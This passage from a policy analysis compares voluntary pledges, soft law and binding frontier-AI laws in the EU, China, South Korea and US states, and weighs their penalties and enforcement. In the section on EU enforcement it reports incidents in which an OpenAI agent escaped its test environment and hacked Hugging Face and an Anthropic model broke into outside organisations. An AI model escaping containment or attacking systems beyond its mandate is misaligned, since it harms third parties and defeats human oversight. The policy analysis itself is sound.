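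The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories agreed to publish a safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, counted 20 signatories after four more companies joined, and 12 companies with published policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored those 12 policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

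Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, so low marks for the young AI industry are not surprising. It is fairer to compare AI companies with what the industry already promises. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, at 75% against 20%, and this is where AI companies have the most to learn from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

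Stelling and colleagues assessed what the policies promise, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Most of the policies also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A company can hardly break such a promise, so finding perfect compliance with it would mean little.

The newest assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four received a lower grade this time and one received a higher grade.

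Besides compliance, the index covers safety benchmarks and whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. It also added indicators on military use and major incidents, which may explain some of the lower grades. Its most useful finding for judging voluntary commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. Those pledges would have burdened the companies more than any other part of the voluntary system.

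The White House tried to strengthen the system on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models reached outside systems during testing. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that sets out four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team and an outside auditor each verify that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. These checks would fill some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, especially in auditing.

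The accord creates no legal duty, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Donald Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These deadlines make the pledge easier to check than the 2023 one. But the companies will hire their own auditors, who may have a reason to be lenient if they want their contracts renewed.

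### Four governments that rely on guidance

The United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and India have relied mainly on non-binding measures for general AI safety, while passing binding rules on narrower harms.

Britain's 2023 white paper gave existing regulators five principles, including safety and fairness, to apply within their own fields. It argued that rigid new requirements "could hold back AI innovation". The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the party had not introduced them by the end of July 2026. The government relies instead on companies voluntarily letting the AI Security Institute test their models.

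Japan has moved closest to a general AI law without making it enforceable. In 2024, two ministries combined their advice in the AI Guidelines for Business. The 2025 promotion act asks companies to cooperate with government policy and allows the state to investigate harmful uses and advise the firms involved, but it contains no fines. The government justified the act by saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that much of the public was anxious about it. A law without fines may work better in Japan than elsewhere if Japanese firms treat ministry guidance as an order.

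Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and has since added versions for generative AI and for AI agents. It also offers AI Verify, free software that companies can use to test their own systems. Singapore depends on foreign technology firms and on trade, so it benefits from rules that fit with those of other countries. In 2023 its regulator and NIST published a table matching AI Verify to the American framework. Singapore does legislate where it sees a specific danger, as in a 2024 law that bans deepfakes of election candidates.

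India has favoured self-regulation and voluntary disclosure to encourage innovation, according to *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). The government's November 2025 guidelines include the principle "Innovation over Restraint" and conclude that existing laws can address many of the risks. India was still setting up its safety institute in early 2026. Its main binding step is a synthetic-content amendment to its information technology rules, which covers misleading media but not model testing.

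### The argument over soft law

Gutierrez and Marchant call soft law "more flexible and adaptable" than legislation, and there is good evidence that it is faster. The White House accord came less than three weeks after news of a further security incident at Anthropic, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Soft law is also easy to revise: the US Department of Transportation had reached version 4.0 of its guidance on self-driving cars by January 2020. But a government can weaken guidance as easily as it can improve it. Goswami and colleagues report that the Trump administration has been revising the NIST framework to remove its advice on reducing bias.

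Soft law also crosses borders because it is not tied to one country's legal system. The Seoul commitments covered Chinese and American companies when no treaty on frontier safety did. Voluntary measures can outlast binding ones. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but left the 2023 pledges in place.

The most serious argument for relying on voluntary measures is that governments don't yet know enough to write good rules. The investor Martin Casado wants new regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, also asked for strong evidence before highly committal policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote both in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and reply that waiting makes evidence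 harder to get, because companies hold much of it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

They propose regulating the process first, through duties to document and disclose, and leaving limits on the technology until later. That seems right for frontier AI. Requiring a company to report its test results takes much less foresight than deciding which models it may build. Casado gives a lack of knowledge as a reason to wait, and the reports would supply that knowledge.

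Casper and colleagues also argue that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They found that five of the 17 researchers had for-profit affiliations that their article did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute the researchers' argument. The two camps also overlap, since Bommasani co-wrote the study that found patchy compliance with the White House pledges.

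The June 2026 executive order offers more direct evidence of industry influence. An earlier draft would have invited companies to give the government 90 days with a new model before release, and the signed version cut this to 30. The Washington Times (2026) reported that opposition to the draft was attributed to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico's description of the change as the industry's "latest victory". Companies reportedly worried that the longer window might delay products and stop them sharing models with allied governments for testing. But companies also lobby against binding laws, sometimes successfully, so industry influence is not a reason to prefer one kind of instrument over another.

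The lack of sanctions is the more serious problem because it also makes uptake uneven. In the White House study, the six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Most of the compliance came from companies that already cared about safety, or about looking safe. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 accord. A company that keeps a demanding promise while its rivals ignore theirs loses ground, and some developers gave this as their reason for weakening their pledges to pause. Legislation could fix this by holding every company to the same requirements.

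Mistral, which is based in the EU and subject to the strictest AI law, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. This gives defenders of soft law only weak evidence against legislation, because the index uses information from before August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

### Soft tools for promotion

Governments also promote AI by persuasion. Many publish national strategies, run awareness campaigns or give businesses free advice on adopting AI. Investors can learn from a strategy what the government wants, but the strategy does not oblige anyone to build a data centre.

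Persuasion to promote AI and persuasion to make it safe differ in the government action that accompanies them. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025 together with three executive orders, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). One sped up the building of data centres, another set up a programme to promote American AI exports, and the third told agencies which language models to buy. No comparable orders accompanied the safety accord of September 2026. Trump signed an executive order on the day of the accord, but it told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

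### How guidance acquires legal force

A voluntary promise can become enforceable once a company advertises it. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices, and it could apply the same reasoning to a developer that falsely claimed to follow a safety standard. Companies can avoid this risk by promising less.

Guidance can also influence a court's view of reasonable care. Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence has to show that it was careless, and can cite the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of what a careful developer does. The developer can cite the same documents in its defence, but following common practice does not guarantee that it will win. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather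 warnings, even though few tugs carried such radios at the time. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Negligence law suits ordinary injuries better than catastrophes, because a lawsuit begins only after the harm.

A government can also make a standard binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts.

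A legislature can reward companies for following guidance or punish them for departing from it. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI. The EU accepts adherence to a code of practice as one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The rule also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because the fine applies to promises they have chosen to make.

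## Binding safety laws

Several laws, including California's, now bind the companies building the most capable models. The European Union, China and South Korea also have rules in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The claim that governments leave AI safety to guidance is therefore out of date, although many of the duties in these laws are only to publish or report something.

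In the table, "operations" are the calculations used to train a model, which lawmakers use as a rough stand-in for its capability.

| Law | Whom it covers | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
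| China's measures on generative AI (2023) and labelling (2025) | Services open to the public in mainland China, and platforms that carry AI-generated content | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Suspension of the service, plus fines under data and cybersecurity laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies offering AI in South Korea, with safety duties above 10²⁶ operations | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
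| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### The European rules

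The AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates AI by how it is used. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban on those apps took effect on 2 December 2026. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

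The tier below the bans covers "high-risk" uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Legislators meant the rules for these uses to be the core of the Act, but most do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed their start from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the regulation to 27 July 2026.

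Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps updating, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks that the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that Brussels only gained time. But the sixteen-month delay matters to someone whom a CV-sorting system rejects in early 2027, because Europe's strictest law on everyday AI harms will not yet apply.

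The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Every provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some relief for open-source models.

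The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", meaning risk from its advanced capabilities that could spread widely. Its developer then has four more duties, which go well beyond disclosure. Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the developer to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

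Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, adds some detail. Its strictest term, Measure 4.2, commits a company to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. But under Measure 4.1 the company itself defines "acceptable". It must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, at least one of which the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Frontier safety is therefore more central to European regulation than one would expect from word counts in policy texts.

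The code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other large Western developers signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only following official European standards does that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Refusing to sign still creates extra work, because the company must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission must also consider a signatory's commitments when it sets a fine.

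### Europe's first enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It starts by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and request access to the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

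Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly cover documentation and representation in the EU, but oddly not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can request a specific safety measure only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That is a fairly high bar for a new office facing a developer with far more technical staff. Restricting or recalling a model does not require such an evaluation and only has to be necessary and appropriate.

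*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that ignores any of these requests, gives misleading answers, or breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. A breach of Article 55 can therefore lead to a fine by itself, despite the gap in Article 93. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

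The first regulatory step came within weeks, when the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The main test then came from two summer incidents, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

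Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Nobody has yet paid a fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

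Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. According to a recital, this exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for research or prototyping before release. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents.

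The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. Stanciuc's article describes another route, which treats the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Much may depend on whether the models involved, or versions of them, were already on sale, because the exemption for work before release would then be hard to invoke. If they were not, the Commission would be asking the courts to read a research exemption narrowly in its first case. If it lost, Europe's strictest AI law would not cover the stage at which developers first find out what a model can do.

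### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services open to the public but exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them publicly. Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information and prevent discrimination. They must also keep out content that the state considers subversive or contrary to "core socialist values".

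A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means most chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a technical standard, the company assembles at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also prepares questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. To prevent blanket censorship, the model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

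Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with a mark that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for this metadata and warn users when content appears to be synthetic.

The generative AI measures carry no fines of their own, because regulators dropped a proposed fine of up to 100,000 yuan from the draft. Officials can warn a provider, order corrections, suspend the service or act under other laws, such as the personal information law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. Enforcement is frequent. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. This is the largest enforcement record of any AI law covered here, though it mostly concerns online content.

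South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Operators of "high-impact" AI, such as systems for medical care or hiring, must manage risks and keep a human in charge. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor for accidents and report the results to the science ministry. Officials reportedly said at the law's launch that no existing model met all the criteria for these last duties.

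The penalties are small. A company faces a fine of up to 30 million won for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative or ignoring an order from the ministry. A developer that breaches the frontier safety duty can be fined only if it then ignores a ministry order. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, which rules out fines before 2027.

### California, New York and Illinois

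SB 53 requires a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must follow the framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Unlike the European rules, it clearly covers unreleased models, since companies must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

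The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can plausibly dispute what the rules mean, and the attorney general would have to prove the company's interpretation wrong.

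New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. The state had opened registration for developers by November 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could settle the kind of dispute that the Midas Project raised, or at least force a company to write a framework that others can check.

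### Duties to disclose and duties to be safe

| Law | What a developer must disclose | What it must do to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a training summary, incidents | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it |
| China | A filing with test results, labels on content | Keep prohibited content below set limits |
| South Korea | Use of generative AI, results of risk management | Reduce risks throughout the model's life |
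| California and New York | A safety framework, model reports, incidents | Follow its own framework |
| Illinois | Similar to California | Similar to California, with an outside audit each year |

Only China's rules set a numerical limit that a model can fail to meet, and the limit applies to the model's answers, not to its ability to help build a weapon or resist human control. The EU and South Korea require developers to reduce risk but don't specify to what level. The American laws leave almost everything to the company, so a developer that published a framework with low standards and followed it exactly would comply.

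Disclosure gives regulators evidence they would otherwise lack, as Casper and colleagues argued, and exposes companies to embarrassment and lawsuits. But a law that requires disclosure is only a partial counterexample to the claim that governments leave safety to voluntary action.

Penalties matter too. The smallest company that New York's law covers earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% is worth about eleven days' revenue to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Suppose that a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue finds a dangerous flaw, and that fixing it before release would delay the model and cost $100 million. A fine deters the company from skipping the fix if

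p × F > G,

where p is the probability of being fined, F is the fine and G is the gain from skipping the fix. The largest EU fine would be $300 million, so the company would need to expect at least a one-in-three chance of paying it. With a $1 million fine, even certain punishment would not be enough. Reputation and the threat of private lawsuits may do more than the fine in the American states.

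### Whether any of these laws can stop a release

The EU does not require a licence to release an AI model. Under the code, a signatory gives the AI Office a detailed report on a model by the day of release. In some cases, it may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim one. The AI Office receives the company's general safety framework at least a few days earlier, but the framework describes the company's method and does not include the model's test results. The Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal only after establishing a reason, and by then millions of people may be using the model. Recalling a model with downloadable weights would achieve very little, since nobody can retrieve the copies.

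The threat of recall and a large fine may still make a developer more careful before release. The EU's powers are less certain over a model that a company uses internally but never sells. A company that uses such a model for ordinary business, and not solely for scientific research, has arguably put it into service, but no court has ruled on this.

China comes closest to requiring a licence, because a company cannot lawfully release a chatbot to the public before it passes the assessment. A model that passes could still be dangerous in ways the test does not measure, and a laboratory can train and use a more dangerous model internally without filing. China's system shows that a government can check many models before release. Extending the test to weapons or cyberattacks would be technically harder, because a few hundred questions are a poor measure of what a determined expert could extract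 from a model.

South Korea's ministry can order a company to stop a violation, but the fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won. None of the three American laws gives the government the power to block a model.

Two American state legislatures have passed bans on releasing dangerous frontier models, but neither ban became law. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has no such ban. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December,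 after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

### Law as a tool for promotion

Governments also use law to promote AI, mostly by removing duties or creating exceptions to them. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts research and requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, though the Omnibus delayed the sandbox requirement until August 2027. A company that follows the sandbox's plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the Act in the sandbox, but it remains liable for harm to others.

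A single law often covers both AI safety and AI promotion. South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for research support, AI data centres and industrial clusters alongside its safety duties. California's SB 53 also created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. China amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, to promise both state support for algorithms and computing infrastructure and stronger risk monitoring in the same article.

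Faster permits can be worth more to a developer than a grant, because a data centre earns nothing while it waits for approval. President Trump's July 2025 order on data-centre permits covers, among others, projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or at least $500 million in investment. It directs agencies to look for ways to exempt these projects from full environmental review and to open federal land for building.

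### Federal attempts to override state laws

The most ambitious American proposal to promote AI through law would remove the states' safety rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation, as part of a budget bill. The Senate struck the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed that year.

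On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered excessive. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws, and it threatened to withhold some federal funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would replace many state rules. None of this had displaced New York's law by November 2026, when the state was still registering developers.

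A president cannot cancel a state law by order, but Congress can override it or a court can strike it down. The task force's constitutional argument is that states are regulating commerce beyond their borders. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise most of the pigs. A law requiring disclosure from developers that operate in California looks easier to defend than that ban, although free-speech objections to forced disclosure could be more serious than the commerce argument.

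Supporters of an override argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and favour China. This argument is fair for the hundreds of state bills on hiring, insurance or chatbots, but much weaker for frontier safety, because New York and Illinois largely copied California, and a company can satisfy all three by meeting the shortest deadline and the strictest audit rule. An override would make more sense if it set a federal standard at least as strong as the state laws. Trump's order would leave some state powers intact, including rules on child safety and states' own purchasing of AI.

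### Why some governments legislate

One well-known explanation for Europe's preference for rules is the EU's limited money. Giandomenico Majone argued in *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe* (1994) that the European Commission could expand its influence mainly by regulating, because its small budget was largely committed to farming and poorer regions, while companies and national governments would pay to comply with its rules. The EU's budget is still only about 1% of its members' national income, while national governments spend close to half of theirs. Under the AI Act, the EU could fine Microsoft several times the amount it has firmly committed to AI gigafactories.

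Majone's argument explains why the EU would choose law over money, but it explains the AI Act's frontier rules less well. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the European Parliament, which represent national governments and voters, added it later. The Commission also proposed the Omnibus that delayed its own high-risk rules, and an institution seeking power through regulation would be unlikely to do that. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Majone would predict. Small budgets probably make regulation attractive without determining what it covers. California also legislated, although its budget is far larger relative to its economy than the EU's.

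The number of obstacles to passing a law seems to affect the timing of AI policy more than its direction. In the US, the Senate's 60-vote threshold makes it hard to pass either a national safety law or one that overrides state laws. States where one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office, such as California, New York and Illinois, have passed their own laws. China's regulators moved quickly partly because their AI measures needed no vote in the legislature. But Britain, where a government with a large majority faces few obstacles, promised a frontier bill and has not introduced one, while the EU passed its Act despite needing agreement among 27 governments and a parliament.

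Lobbying has affected the texts more clearly. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had pressed for lighter rules. The final Act kept binding duties but let companies show compliance through a code, which looks like a compromise. In the US, technology investors and OpenAI's president helped fund a political group with more than $100 million, which campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Companies seem to have had more success weakening safety laws than preventing them. The best evidence for this is that the release bans were dropped.

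Competition between governments may lead them to loosen their safety laws, and fear of falling behind helped delay the EU's high-risk rules after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. But strict rules can also spread. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) argues that companies often apply the strictest rules of a large market everywhere, because running one version is cheaper than running several. This should work fairly well for frontier testing, since a developer that evaluates a model for Europe has also evaluated it for America. It works less well for features that a company can switch off by region. Meta held back some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing unclear regulation.

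In the United States, California set its rules first. New York and Illinois followed, but New York gave up its stricter rules to match California's.

Bargaining power may matter more than any of these. A rule for model developers works only if they would rather obey than leave, and few countries have a market large enough or host enough developers to be sure of that. This fits Schwab and colleagues' finding that countries without frontier developers rarely bind them. Even the EU needs things from the companies it regulates. In May 2026 Commission officials planned to meet Anthropic to learn about its Mythos model and ask for European access to it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Commission gained the power to fine the company a few months later. But bargaining power cannot be the whole explanation, because India has one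 of the world's largest markets and still relies mainly on guidance for model safety.

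## How a condition on public money binds a company

A government that cannot pass a safety law, or does not want to, can still write safety duties into its contracts and grants. The British legal scholar Terence Daintith explained why this route is legally easier in *Legal Analysis of Economic Policy* (1982). He distinguished two kinds of government power. *Imperium* is power by force, or usually the threat of it, as when a law bans a product and sets a fine for breaking the ban. *Dominium* is power by wealth, as when a ministry signs a contract or pays a subsidy.

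The government's powers to command and to spend developed under different legal controls. In 1611 English judges told James I that he could not stop new building in London by proclamation, and since 1689 a British government that wants to command people has almost always needed Parliament's consent. That rule protects people from an oppressive ruler, whereas Parliament took control of spending because it feared the king would waste its taxes and come back for more. Spending laws therefore fix how much money goes to which purpose and often leave the terms to officials, so a minister can put into a contract a duty that would need an act of Parliament if it applied to everyone.

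In 1975 a British government with a weak position in Parliament used public contracts and grants to hold down pay. It withheld them from firms that gave large rises, and wrote restrictive terms into some of those it awarded. Critics called the policy unconstitutional but struggled to say why. Daintith traces their unease partly to its vagueness. In the policy's last phase the government wanted settlements to average 10%, so officials had to judge firms case by case. A ministry that required "adequate safety" from its AI suppliers would invite the same complaint of vagueness.

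### From authority to remedy

A condition on public money has to get through six steps before it changes what a company does. The US Defense Department's cybersecurity rules for suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information show all six.

| Step | What happens | In US defence cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A law lets the buyer set terms of this kind | Acts of Congress allow the department to make purchasing rules |
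| Written term | Officials put the duty into the contract | Clause 252.204-7012 requires suppliers to protect the information |
| Acceptance | The company signs | It takes on 110 security requirements from a NIST publication |
| Flow-down | The company puts the same duty into its subcontracts | Subcontractors that handle the information take on the requirements too |
| Checking | Somebody finds out whether the company complies | The company assesses itself every three years and affirms its compliance every year |
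| Remedy | The buyer acts on a breach | The department can withhold payment, end the contract or sue |

A buyer cannot normally add a duty to an existing contract unless the supplier agrees, so a new condition spreads only as old contracts expire. Conditions that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors, known as flow-down terms, are harder to enforce because the government has no contract with the subcontractors. If a subcontractor breaks such a term, the main contractor usually has to act, and it may prefer not to find out. This matters for AI because the company that sells a ministry a chatbot often runs it on another company's model.

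### A simple model of acceptance and compliance

Daintith argues that commands and payments both work by changing the relative cost of the choices people face. A company weighs a penalty by the chance of detection and prosecution, with some allowance for the moral cost of breaking a rule. The same reasoning gives a simple model of a condition on public money. Let V be the value of the money to the firm before it pays for the condition, C the cost of complying, p the chance that somebody finds a breach, and L the loss if they do. A firm that means to comply accepts when

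V > C,

and once it has accepted, it has a financial reason to comply only when

pL > C.

The second test is the same as for fines under the EU's AI Act. Suppose complying costs a firm $50 million and a discovered breach costs it $300 million.

| Value of the money | Chance of discovery | Gain from complying | Gain from breaching | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | 10% | $150m | $200m − $30m = $170m | Accept and breach |
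| $200m | 25% | $150m | $200m − $75m = $125m | Accept and comply |
| $30m | 25% | −$20m | $30m − $75m = −$45m | Decline |

The break-even chance of discovery is C/L, or one in six, which does not include the contract's value, V. Offering more money persuades more firms to sign, but it gives them no extra reason to comply unless they would also lose the contract for a breach, in which case V becomes part of L.

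In the last row the firm declines, so no duty arises. If the chance of discovery falls to 5%, an honest firm still declines, because complying would lose it $20 million, but a firm that intends to cheat now expects to gain $15 million. An expensive condition with weak checks can therefore drive away careful suppliers and keep careless ones.

A harsher penalty clause costs the government nothing to write, but there are limits to how much it can raise L, the firm's loss if caught. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, and a ministry that depends on a supplier will hesitate to end its contract. Raising p, the chance of detecting a breach, requires inspectors or employees with a reason to speak up.

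### The False Claims Act

In the United States, the False Claims Act raises both. Congress passed it in 1863 against suppliers who cheated the Union army. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for public money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. If a court put the government's loss in the example at $100 million, tripling it would give the $300 million used for L.

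Under the act, a company that breaks a promise may have committed fraud if it certified that it kept the promise, which is why the annual affirmation in the defence rules matters. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the record for almost a year. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

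That sum is small compared with the $300 million in the example. An honest mistake is not fraud, so a vague safety term is hard to enforce this way. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the false statement must also matter to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew about a breach and paid anyway, the company has a strong defence. A government that wants to use the act for AI safety would need terms precise enough for a company to know when its statements are false.

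### Rewards and penalties in a race

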